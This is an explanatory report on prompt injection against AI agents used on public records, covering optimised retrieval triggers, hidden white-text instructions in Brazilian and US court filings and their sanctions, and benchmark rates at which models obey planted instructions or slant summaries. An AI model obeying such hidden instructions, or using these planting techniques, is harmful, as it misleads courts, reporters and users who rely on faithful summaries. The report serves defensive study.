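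They then put a short string of words or word fragments, called a trigger, in front of the instruction. Its only purpose is to make the item look relevant. If *q* is the question, *a* the planted instruction, *x* the trigger and *E* the embedding model, the attacker wants to maximise

sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *a*)),

where sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The item reaches the top five if its score beats that of the fifth-best genuine document. To find a good trigger, the program generates thousands of random strings, scores them, and bases the next batch on the highest-scoring fifth. With OpenAI's embedding model this cost about $0.21 per question.

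On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten fragments put the planted item in the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 fragments to reach a success rate above 80% in most cases. Repeating the question in front of the instruction was much less effective, and worked only about 20% of the time on one collection. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but competition from genuine documents did. On MS MARCO, the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and about 0.82 where it failed.

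### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in this study cannot see the other documents or the inner workings of any model, but knows the question and can send text to the embedding model and see the numbers it returns.

A filer gains little from knowing the exact wording of the question. Paraphrasing the question reduced success by less than 10% on most collections, and preparing the trigger against several paraphrases removed the loss. The filer still has to guess the subject, but a question like "what did the county pay Quillmere?" is easy to predict.

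Knowing the embedding model matters more. A trigger made with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Triggers made with OpenAI's model transferred better, reaching the top five results 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Newsrooms rarely announce which embedding model they use, so a filer would have to guess or try several.

The trigger's position in the text can also matter. With OpenAI's embeddings, a trigger that worked 80% of the time at the start of a text almost never worked when the researchers moved it 20 positions further in. Most of the other models were far less sensitive to position. Indexing software usually cuts a long filing into passages, and a filer can't easily predict where the cuts will fall.

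The 11 collections cover subjects such as biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, but none is a court docket or a company register. Their documents average between 46 and 232 words, while a single court exhibit can run to hundreds of pages. A busy docket also contains many documents about the same few people and events, so a planted document should face more competition for retrieval there, though it may face hardly any when the question is about an obscure contractor. The results are good evidence that the retrieval barrier is weak in general, but they don't give a success rate for public records.

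The closest test to an investigation used one person's mailbox from the Enron emails, which a US energy regulator made public while investigating the company. Chang and colleagues wrote ten questions with the help of an AI model and planted one email for each. The agents often reworded the question before searching, yet emails with a trigger still reached the top five search results in at least 98% of cases. Retrieving the email was not always enough to change the answer. In one task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 16% of runs. The study tested only similarity search. Systems that also match keywords or re-rank the results with a second model might rank the planted email lower.

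### Agents that search by name and date

In the sample query that Nguyen and colleagues published, the Epstein Files Engine searched the released files by name, not by similarity of meaning. A trigger tuned to an embedding model would not affect this search, and an attacker would not need one, because the query fetches the full text of each matching page, including any instruction hidden there, whatever its subject.

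When an agent searches by company name, planted text only needs to be on a page that contains the name. Quillmere's own bid naturally does, and an outsider who wants to reach people investigating the company can write its name next to the instruction. On a register or a complaint dataset, the agent might instead filter by date, amount or category, which the filer often supplies. A business could choose the category that investigators are most or least likely to search.

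A filer can also hide a page from searches by name. If the page shows "Quillmere" but its text layer contains different letters, a search for "Quillmere" will not find it. The reporter would then get a report that is accurate about the other pages but omits the relevant one. Liu and Ming's replacement techniques could probably hide a page this way, although they tested summaries and answers rather than database searches.

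Some newsrooms use both approaches. The Times also built tools to search the Epstein images and videos by meaning, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry. A planted item that one tool misses may therefore turn up in another.

### When the agent reads the whole file

Some systems don't need to search. When a reporter uses the Times's Cheatsheet to classify every row of a dataset, the model reads every row, so a planted cell needs no trigger to reach it.

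Courts offer a filer an even better opportunity. The CIJMG note covers AI tools that summarise a case or draft a decision for a judge. Such a tool starts with the file of a single case, and the model can read all of it if it is short enough. With a longer file, the system may have to select passages, which brings back the retrieval barrier. Even then, the litigant knows which case the tool will read and roughly what the judge will ask it to do.

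## Hidden instructions found in court filings

Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked in November 2025 whether litigants would start hiding instructions to AI tools in their court filings. Instructions hidden in white text had already turned up in academia. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, he imagined such instructions biasing a summary towards one side, getting a defective filing past an automated check, and making a scheduling tool move a case to the front of the queue. He called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

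Some Brazilian lawyers may already have been hiding instructions in court filings in 2025. A petition filed in São Paulo that year contained hidden instructions that the court didn't notice until 2026, and the case that led to the first known sanction also has a 2025 case number.

### The Parauapebas labour court

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for severance, overtime and hazard pay. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the 15-page judgment also punished two lawyers. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, names the judge as Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior.

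Sagin quotes the ruling at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The worker's lawyers had put a line of white capital letters on the white background of the initial petition. The line, addressed to artificial intelligence, was an instruction to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command.

The word "contest" suggests that the lawyers were thinking of the other side, since defendants contest petitions. An employer's lawyer who asked a chatbot to draft a defence might have received a feeble one. The court also had an AI tool, Galileu, which helps labour judges draft decisions. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, assume that Galileu was the target. The employer never filed a defence, and the worker won part of the claim.

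The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar and to the labour court's disciplinary office. Brazilian law normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, so the judge had to explain why the court could fine them directly. That rule protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients legitimately, but in the judge's view it does not cover "sabotage" of the justice system. The judge also reasoned that drafting a petition is entirely the lawyer's responsibility, and that the client had neither the technical knowledge nor the access to write the hidden line. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not the command worked.

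The lawyers disputed the fine, saying they had wanted to protect their client from AI (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the hidden instruction's wording, which would mainly have weakened the opposing party's defence.

Accounts differ on whether Galileu or the court found the text. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, and Bush and Gray write that Galileu detected and blocked it before the model could process it. JetStream's *AI Advisory* says that Galileu identified it while the judge was reviewing the petition. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of a state bar, says that the court noticed something odd about the document's formatting and changed the font colour to reveal the words.

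Both accounts could be true if Galileu flagged the text and the judge then checked the file. The further claim that Galileu blocked the text would, if true, be important evidence that a court's filter had worked in practice. But Sagin writes that, judging by public documentation, Brazilian courts mostly rely on human review and do not generally filter hidden text from incoming PDFs, so the block is plausible but unconfirmed. Sources also differ on the date of the ruling, which Alcântara gives as May 13.

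### Other cases in Brazil

Other Brazilian courts soon found hidden text too. On May 13, the technology committee of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, discussed press reports about hidden commands, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026). Tavares reports that the court opened an internal investigation a week later. By June 3, the committee was looking at a preliminary analysis of how to detect such text.

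The 2025 petition in São Paulo was part of a case against a bank. White text in the petition instructed any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. Judge Diego Marcussi demanded an explanation from the lawyer on May 19, 2026. The court told Tavares it had found the text through supervised use of its own AI tools. The law firm said many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from.

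In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, lawyers for Banco BMG found hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal against the bank. The text was an instruction to favour the claimant over the bank in any summary. A judge fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100 on May 29. Ferraz (2026) reports in *Prompt injection no TJMG* that the text was in the page footers, and describes a second case in the state capital, Belo Horizonte, in which a lawyer had instructed the AI to grant requests without careful analysis. The judges fined both lawyers and referred them to the bar and the police.

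The next fine was larger. Judge Philippe Guimarães Padilha Vilar in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, imposed penalties totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer after finding hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

In a July case, a state deputy in Paraná asked the state's audit court, which examines public spending, to suspend a police surveillance programme. Bahia Notícias' *Petição de deputado ao TCE-PR continha instrução oculta* reports that people linked to the programme then accused the deputy of hiding instructions in the petition. The instructions, written in white text, were to give the petition the highest urgency rating, send the case to either of two named members of the court, and replace any summary with a statement that the court should grant the request at once.

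None of that happened. An electronic draw assigned the case to a different member, and the court had not suspended the programme when the story appeared. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all spotted the hidden text in a test, but the testers had asked them whether the file contained hidden commands, a hint that an agent doesn't get from an ordinary request for a summary. The deputy and the lawyer who drafted the petition denied knowing about the text.

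Denials like these complicate the legal position. CIJMG (2026), the guidance from the Minas Gerais courts, distinguishes hidden prompts from AI errors such as invented precedents. It treats filing an invented precedent as carelessness, and a hidden prompt as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. Hidden prompts do seem to be deliberate, since white text addressed to an AI is seldom an accident. But a colleague, an assistant or whoever wrote the template may have added the text, and the lawyer who signs the filing may never have seen it.

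Criminal liability is less settled than fines. Sagin notes that some Brazilian scholars would treat hidden instructions as procedural fraud, a crime that carries three months to two years of detention. The statute was written for people who tamper with a place, a thing or a person to mislead a judge or an expert, and its use against hidden text is disputed.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

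Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, 2026, Elliott filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to respond properly. White text at the top and bottom of the motion instructed any AI model to agree with the filing and to correct a clerk's earlier denial by granting the request.

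The court noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than the others. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the order describing this and gives the type size as 3 points. Lee and Wood put it at 4 points and write that Judge Walter Spader caught the passage on a printout. The ruling mentions only "tiny-point type". The printout account is plausible because white text is invisible on white paper but still leaves a gap.

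Spader ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text in filings. Elliott then hid more text, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip. One of these messages was in a document filed the morning of the hearing.

Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* reproduces Elliott's explanation. Some of the court's orders had consisted of only the word "DENIED", and Elliott claimed to be checking whether anyone was really reading the filings. Elliott said the hidden text in the second filing was a copying mistake and the later messages were jokes.

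Elliott defended the audit in an email to 404 Media, arguing that nobody would discover the instruction if the court used no AI, and that the instruction would reveal any AI use. The first claim was wrong, because a person discovered the text. The instruction was also a poor way to detect AI use. It was for the AI to agree with the motion, so a favourable ruling would not have shown whether software or a persuaded judge was responsible. Asking the AI for a harmless but unusual word would have been a better test, and would not have helped Elliott win.

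On August 6 Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and allowed the lawsuit to continue on paper. The law firm Alston & Bird believes this was the first US sanction of a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI. Elliott objected that light grey text could survive on paper and enter the record when a clerk scanned it. The objection is partly right, because software may pick up very faint type that a hurried reader misses, though a careful reader could still see it.

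### Why Judge Spader punished a failed attempt

Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instruction could not have affected Spader's rulings. Spader nevertheless held, as the Brazilian judge had in May, that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Spader cited a Brazilian decision in support, after translating it with Google's Gemini.

Punishing attempts makes practical sense. If courts had to prove that hidden text changed a decision, they could rarely punish anyone, because a manipulated ruling looks like an ordinary one. But it also means punishing people whose instructions had no chance of working. Spader dealt with this by choosing a mild sanction that doesn't prevent Elliott from pursuing the case.

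Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a private contact with the judge by one side of a case. Courts forbid these because the other side cannot hear and answer them. Hidden text is likewise an attempt to influence the decision, or the tools that help make it, without the opponent's knowledge. Spader also likened it to sending an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror.

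The comparison works well for text aimed at a court's software, but less well for text aimed at the opponent's. If the Parauapebas lawyers wanted to weaken the employer's defence, their conduct was closer to secretly giving false orders to the other side's assistant than to contacting the judge behind the employer's back. Spader's more general principle covers both situations. A filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and hidden text violates that premise regardless of whose software reads it.

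Spader wrote that Elliott had been free to address the use of AI "in plain, visible words that everyone could see and answer", and treated the decision to hide the words as evidence of bad intent. An instruction in ordinary black type deep in an exhibit would meet that standard, at least formally. A court could probably still punish a litigant who put it there to deceive, but intent would be harder to prove.

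The case also exposed a gap in the rules. In June 2026, Connecticut adopted a rule requiring people who use AI to prepare filings to verify its output, in response to problems such as invented case citations. Elliott's offence concerned the input to other people's AI tools, and Spader acknowledged that the drafters had hardly imagined it. Checking output "does not, by its nature, reach a filer who manipulates the input", so Spader relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. Lee and Wood think most AI policies have the same gap.

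US lawyers who tried this would also be subject to the rules Bush and Gray list, which are the professional duties of candour to the court and fairness to opponents, and the federal rule that allows sanctions for improper filings. These duties do not bind everyone who can get text into a record. For example, Quillmere Paving, the invented road contractor, owes no professional duty of candour to a newspaper's software when it submits a bid to the county.

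### Four hundred hidden words at Brazil's Supreme Court

The first case at Brazil's Supreme Court is the hardest to classify. The Minas Gerais prosecution service had appointed a Black civil servant under a racial quota. A state court annulled the appointment after finding that the vacancy should have gone to open competition, and the civil servant's lawyer appealed to the Supreme Court.

The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to hidden text in one of the lawyer's documents. According to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026), the text was detected by a tool that the court's IT staff had built to find malicious interference. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, confirmed that the document contained two identical hidden passages. Their title referred to strong arguments for hearing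 and granting the appeal, and more than 400 words of argument followed, along with the outcome the lawyer wanted.

The lawyer admitted responsibility and said the client had known nothing about it. The lawyer also said that the lower courts had failed to examine the issue and that distress had led to an "improper measure". When the online vote began on September 25, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum monthly wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also notified the bar and federal prosecutors, and said he does not use AI in his analysis.

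The Parauapebas text was plainly a command and would look absurd in black type. The passages in Zanin's case, as Macia describes them, would look like normal advocacy, because they argued for one side and asked for a result, as an appeal is supposed to. It still seems reasonable to call them a planted instruction, because the lawyer admitted placing them to influence AI tools, although a tool could be influenced by them without obeying a command.

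If a judge's assistant asked a model to summarise the appeal, the model would have no basis for treating the hidden arguments as less genuine than the visible ones, and the repetition might make them seem more important. The title could also matter, because a list of strong arguments for granting an appeal resembles notes that a judge's assistant might write. The experiments on role confusion by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggest that models rely more on a passage's style than on its label. A model might therefore copy the list into its summary as a neutral assessment, though nobody has shown that this happened.

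Training a model to ignore commands in documents would give little protection against this passage, since most of it contains no command. Searching for phrases like "artificial intelligence" could also miss it. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text should catch it, because the arguments appear only in the extracted text.

The same difference could help a journalist. If an agent listed the grounds of the appeal and included one from the hidden passage, the reporter could look for it on the page and not find it. This check would be less useful if the lawyer had made the same arguments openly elsewhere in the document. The agent would then summarize each argument accurately but might give them too much weight.

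### An instruction to refuse every command

Five days later, on September 30, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer was defending someone accused of taking part in the January 8, 2023 attack on Brazil's government buildings. Band's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/1 em R$ 5 mil* reports that a petition contained a hidden instruction to refuse all of GPT's commands. Ferreira Júnior (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA*, reports that the court's system found the instruction, and that the bar and federal prosecutors were to investigate.

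The Supreme Court's technical staff classified the text as a possible attempt to get around safety mechanisms or override the system's instructions. Moraes called the use of hidden commands to influence judicial decisions an obvious affront to the dignity of justice. However, the text contained no request for any particular decision. An AI tool that followed it would most likely have refused to process the petition, and a person would have had to read it instead.

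The lawyer said that a colleague had written the petition and that he had only filed it. By November, the lawyer had appealed the fine and still denied knowing about the hidden text, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The appeal's outcome may help clarify how far a lawyer is responsible for hidden text that someone else wrote.

The fines so far follow no obvious scale. The Parauapebas fine was about 26 times the one Zanin proposed, although Zanin's case involved much more hidden text. This is partly because the Parauapebas judge set the fine as a percentage of a large claim.

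### How many attempts there have been

Ferraz reported in early June that the STJ had identified at least 11 cases in four states. According to RedeTV!, the television programme Fantástico put the total at 83 on November 1, across state courts, the STJ and the Supreme Court. One was a petition in a murder case that asked AI readers to accept the defence's arguments. On November 11, Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that the STJ alone had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings.

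These numbers should not be added together, because they probably overlap and one case can contain several filings. The rise from 11 to 40 does not prove that the practice was spreading, because the STJ had begun to look for it in May. A few lawyers or templates could also account for many of the filings.

The true number of attempts is almost certainly higher than the number found. Several discoveries depended on luck, as with the white space in Connecticut, or on an attentive opponent, as with the bank's lawyers in Ibirité. The São Paulo petition had been in the file for at least four months before the court questioned it. Courts that don't search for hidden text will mostly find the crudest examples, and nobody would have a reason to look for a manipulation that worked.

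Brazil's national repository of case data held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, all in plain text, according to official 2023 figures cited by Sagin. Plain text doesn't record which words were white, so an audit would have to search for suspicious wording and could easily miss a passage like the one in Zanin's case. Sagin may therefore be too optimistic in expecting that any future audit of this archive would easily find hidden commands.

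A systematic search of nearly 200,000 CVs, cited by Bush and Gray, found hidden text intended to influence software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the hidden passages were false data, such as invented skills, rather than instructions. The rate in court filings is presumably lower, because lawyers risk their careers by hiding text and job applicants risk much less. Nearly all the known court cases involve instructions, so if litigants behave at all like job applicants, courts may be overlooking hidden false data.

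More hidden instructions could also be found in filings outside Brazil. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* points out that US courts are adopting different approaches to AI-assisted review of briefs and don't always disclose them. A litigant may therefore not know whether a court uses AI, and an outsider can't easily tell which courts would be worth attacking.

### Whether hidden text has changed any output

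None of these cases shows that hidden text changed what an AI tool produced or what a court decided. In Connecticut there was no AI tool to influence. In Parauapebas the employer filed no defence, and according to the most detailed claims about Galileu, it caught the text. Zanin denied using AI, and the audit court in Paraná did not follow the hidden instructions. The cases are good evidence that people hide instructions in filings, but they provide very little evidence about how often it works.

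The São Paulo case leaves the most room for doubt. The hidden text contained requests for routine steps that courts grant every day, and it went unnoticed for months. If a tool had recommended free legal aid because of the text, the recommendation would have looked normal, but this possibility has not been confirmed.

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporter asked about prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single attempt with a motion that repeated a request the court had already denied. The reporter does not describe a comparison with a clean copy, which would be needed to measure any smaller effect. ChatGPT's explanation is also weak evidence, since a model's plausible account of its answer may not match what influenced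 it.

### What an outside agent would find in the same dockets

Hidden text can still reach other readers after a court discovers it. 404 Media downloaded Elliott's filings from the Connecticut court system's public website after the court had identified the hidden text, and the instructions were still in them. A newsroom's agent that collected the same files would have received the instructions too. A court may have good reason to keep the original as evidence of misconduct, but an agent that downloads only the PDF would not see a warning on the docket page.

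Most of these litigants probably had the court or their opponent in mind, not journalists, but instructions that are broad enough could still affect an investigative agent. The effects below are guesses about what an agent would do if it obeyed the text or, in Zanin's case, took it at face value.

| Filing | What the hidden text sought | Possible effect on a reporter's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | A superficial defence that leaves the documents unchallenged | It might accept the worker's documents too readily |
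| São Paulo | Legal aid, urgent relief and a summons | Probably little, because a reporter asks for none of these |
| Ibirité | Summaries that favour the claimant | A biased summary |
| Paraná audit court | A fixed statement in place of any summary | The petitioner's demand in place of a summary |
| Elliott | Agreement with the motion | It might describe the clerk's denial as a mistake |
| Zanin's case | More weight for the appeal | Hidden arguments in the summary |
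| Moraes's case | Refusal of all commands | It might refuse to process the file |

The instructions about summaries are the most worrying because reporters are likely to ask for summaries. An instruction to grant urgent relief has no obvious use outside a court. An agent that refuses to read a file is a nuisance, but the reporter will notice if the agent reports the refusal. But in a search of thousands of filings, the agent might not report it, and the filing would just be missing from the results.

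Agents used outside the courts may also have less protection. Brazil's Supreme Court has its own detection tool, and CNJ (2026), a technical note from the National Council of Justice, covers safer designs for court systems. A newsroom or small charity that downloads a docket doesn't benefit from either unless it builds something similar. Lee and Wood consider the courtroom attempts the least dangerous kind, partly because researchers had already used hidden text to put a fake login page into vLex's legal research assistant.

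Documents that expose hidden instructions can also spread them. The Parauapebas judgment reproduces the hidden command in full, and news reports copied it. If that was the Brazilian decision that Spader translated, Gemini had to read the command to translate it. An agent that researches these cases will find the same words in rulings, articles and legal commentary, where they are visible and serve a legitimate purpose. A filter that deleted every such passage would remove the evidence the reporter was looking for.

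## How often AI agents obey planted instructions

The best evidence of how often AI tools obey planted instructions comes from experiments in which researchers plant instructions, run a model many times and count how often it obeys. The results vary widely. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, obeyed about one planted instruction in a thousand in one test and about one in eleven in another. No published test appears to closely resemble an audit of public records.

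### What the rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If it obeys in 10 of 200 attempts, the rate is 5%. Some testers instead count a scenario as a successful attack if any attempt in it succeeds, so the rate can rise with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The rate also depends on the task. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

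The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A static test replays known attacks, which developers may already have trained the model to resist. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows something about the defence and designs text to beat it, often revising the text after each failure. A filer rarely learns whether a planted instruction worked on a newsroom's agent, so revising it is difficult. But many AI tools run on commercial models that anyone can pay to use, so a filer could test the instruction on the same model before filing it.

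Most tests give the attacker a harmful goal, such as sending private data to a stranger. Testers can easily check whether the agent sent the data, and developers train their models to refuse. A slanted summary is harder to detect, because testers must compare it with a summary of the same record without the planted text to tell how far it has shifted.

All these rates apply only when the model reads the planted text. In the retrieval experiments by Chang, Bao and colleagues, ordinary planted instructions never reached the top five search results, so the rate for a complete system could be much lower.

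### Results for current models

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. It built a benchmark of 37 scenarios from 1,804 competition attacks that had worked on many models. The attackers' goals included stealing or destroying data and moving money.

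Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. There were five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, as it would for a customer, and the success rate was about the same with or without this handoff.

Most of the successful attacks came when the agent was operating a computer through its graphical interface, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.0% when the agent called software tools. That is encouraging for investigative agents, because many of them query databases.

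Other companies' models did much worse on the benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, obeyed the planted instructions 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the result. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard safety filters, while the other companies' public services may not have had comparable protection. Even so, the gap is large enough that a newsroom's choice of model probably matters a great deal.

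Anthropic also reports a tougher test of coding agents, using an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models.

| Model | Known attacks, 1 attempt | Known attacks, 15 attempts | Shade, share of attempts | Shade, scenarios lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
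| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust of the three against known attacks but did worse than Opus 5 against Shade. Claude Sonnet 5 did better against Shade than all three. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Sonnet 5 and broke only 7 scenarios. A more capable model is therefore not always safer, and a ranking from one test may not hold in another. These figures are for the models without detectors that look for planted instructions. With the detectors on, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 but still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios.

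Anthropic says the Shade test deliberately favors the attacker, who in real life wouldn't know the exact scenario and would risk discovery by trying repeatedly. This is true of most attacks, but not of those on routine audits, because a contractor can often predict what an auditor will ask about its invoices.

A model's measured attack success rate can also change when the benchmark is updated. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Fable 5.1 card lists Opus 5's rate as 4.8%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan's competitions had produced newer attacks, and Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports. These changes probably explain most of the difference.

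The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% is still consistent with this result. According to Anthropic's later card, attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, still succeed against newer browser agents when the additional safeguards are off. The safeguards therefore seem to account for much of the result.

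*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13% against instructions in outside content. The failure rate would then be about 2.9%. The two companies' figures for GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1 come from different tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker.

Models have clearly become better at resisting planted instructions. In *InjecAgent* (2024), an early benchmark with 1,054 test cases, Zhan and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4 obeyed them 24% of the time. In late 2025, a single strong attack from Gray Swan still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests used different attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Models are still improving, and the figures for Fable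 5.1 may not apply to Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Instructions on live web pages

Benchmarks contain attacks written by people trying to break a model. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked instead for instructions that people had put on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public copy of the web made in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches by hand to remove tutorials and news articles that only discussed such attacks.

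The researchers found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two more search services, which scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers used those services to find more examples, not to estimate how common the practice is.

Eight in a million is a minimum, because the search could miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised or worded in unfamiliar ways. Quillmere's white text, for example, might not contain any of the phrases used in the search. The researchers also report that 99% of the instructions they found are meant to replace the model's task outright, but this is probably partly because the search relied on phrases that do that.

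Some of the instructions have more than one aim, so the figures below overlap.

| Aim | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
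| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this comes from website owners who don't want AI systems copying their pages. In the main sample, the site's own operator had planted 81% of the instructions. Public records are different because the filer usually writes the text and the custodian publishes it. Content that outsiders contribute, such as job advertisements, is the closest match on the web and accounted for 18% of the instructions.

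Promotion is the aim most relevant to an investigation. More than 500 of the instructions, nearly all on one site, told AI readers to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source. An investigative agent that obeyed would stop comparing sources, which is a large part of its job. None of the categories covers hiding wrongdoing from an investigator, though a web search for stock phrases would be a poor way to find instructions with that aim.

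About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display, such as page metadata, and only 236 were visible on the page. The instructions also tended to stay in place. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions.

To find out whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarize the pages they came from. Each model saw each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a clear difference:

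- Plain text: 3.9%
- Web code (HTML): 1.1%
- A structured snapshot of the displayed page: 1.1%
- The full server response: 0.2%

Plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, and many archives of public records circulate as plain text. The low rate for full server responses is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because these inputs were so long that a quarter of the runs ended in an error and produced no summary that could be manipulated.

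Small models obeyed most often, in 8% of runs on plain text. That matters to newsrooms that run small models on their own computers to keep documents confidential. In 800 runs, closed commercial models obeyed only 5 times and pointed out the planted instruction about a quarter of the time. But in six runs across the study, a model recognised the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A warning in an agent's report therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the report is sound.

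The experiment gave models one page at a time and didn't test complete agents. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarizing the page. That test works well when the instruction is to print random numbers, but it would be much more likely to miss a summary that was only more favorable than it should have been. The study is strong evidence that planted instructions are common enough for a busy agent to encounter them, but it doesn't document any harm to a real user.

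### Slanting an assessment

Models that refuse to send money to a stranger may still give biased advice. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller attached instructions to its own product. The experiment covered 144 shopping, travel, research and workplace decisions in each condition. The product always met the simulated customer's basic requirements but was sometimes worse and more expensive than its rivals. The instructions made the customer more likely to choose it in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated customer, by 34 to 77 percentage points on average.

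These gains are far larger than the success rates for harmful actions. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the assistant was GPT-5, an older model. But the difference is plausible, because assistants routinely recommend suitable products and nothing in the answer would look like an attack. An agent that describes a contractor's record a little too generously would be just as hard to catch.

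Peer review is the closest tested parallel to an audit, since the people being assessed write the document that the reviewer reads. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, such as to give only a positive review, were one to three sentences long and often in white or tiny type. One professor defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Matthew Elliott later gave the Connecticut court a similar excuse, but a harmless test word would have been a better trap in both cases.

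Experiments suggest that planted instructions can work. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), a study of AI in scholarly review, reported that hidden text could raise AI reviewers' scores and reduce their agreement with human reviewers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had various models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised the acceptance rate to as high as 100%. However, many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text, so the instructions could barely raise their rates. The success rate of an attack meant to slant an assessment means little unless the researcher also reports how the model rates the same document without the hidden text.

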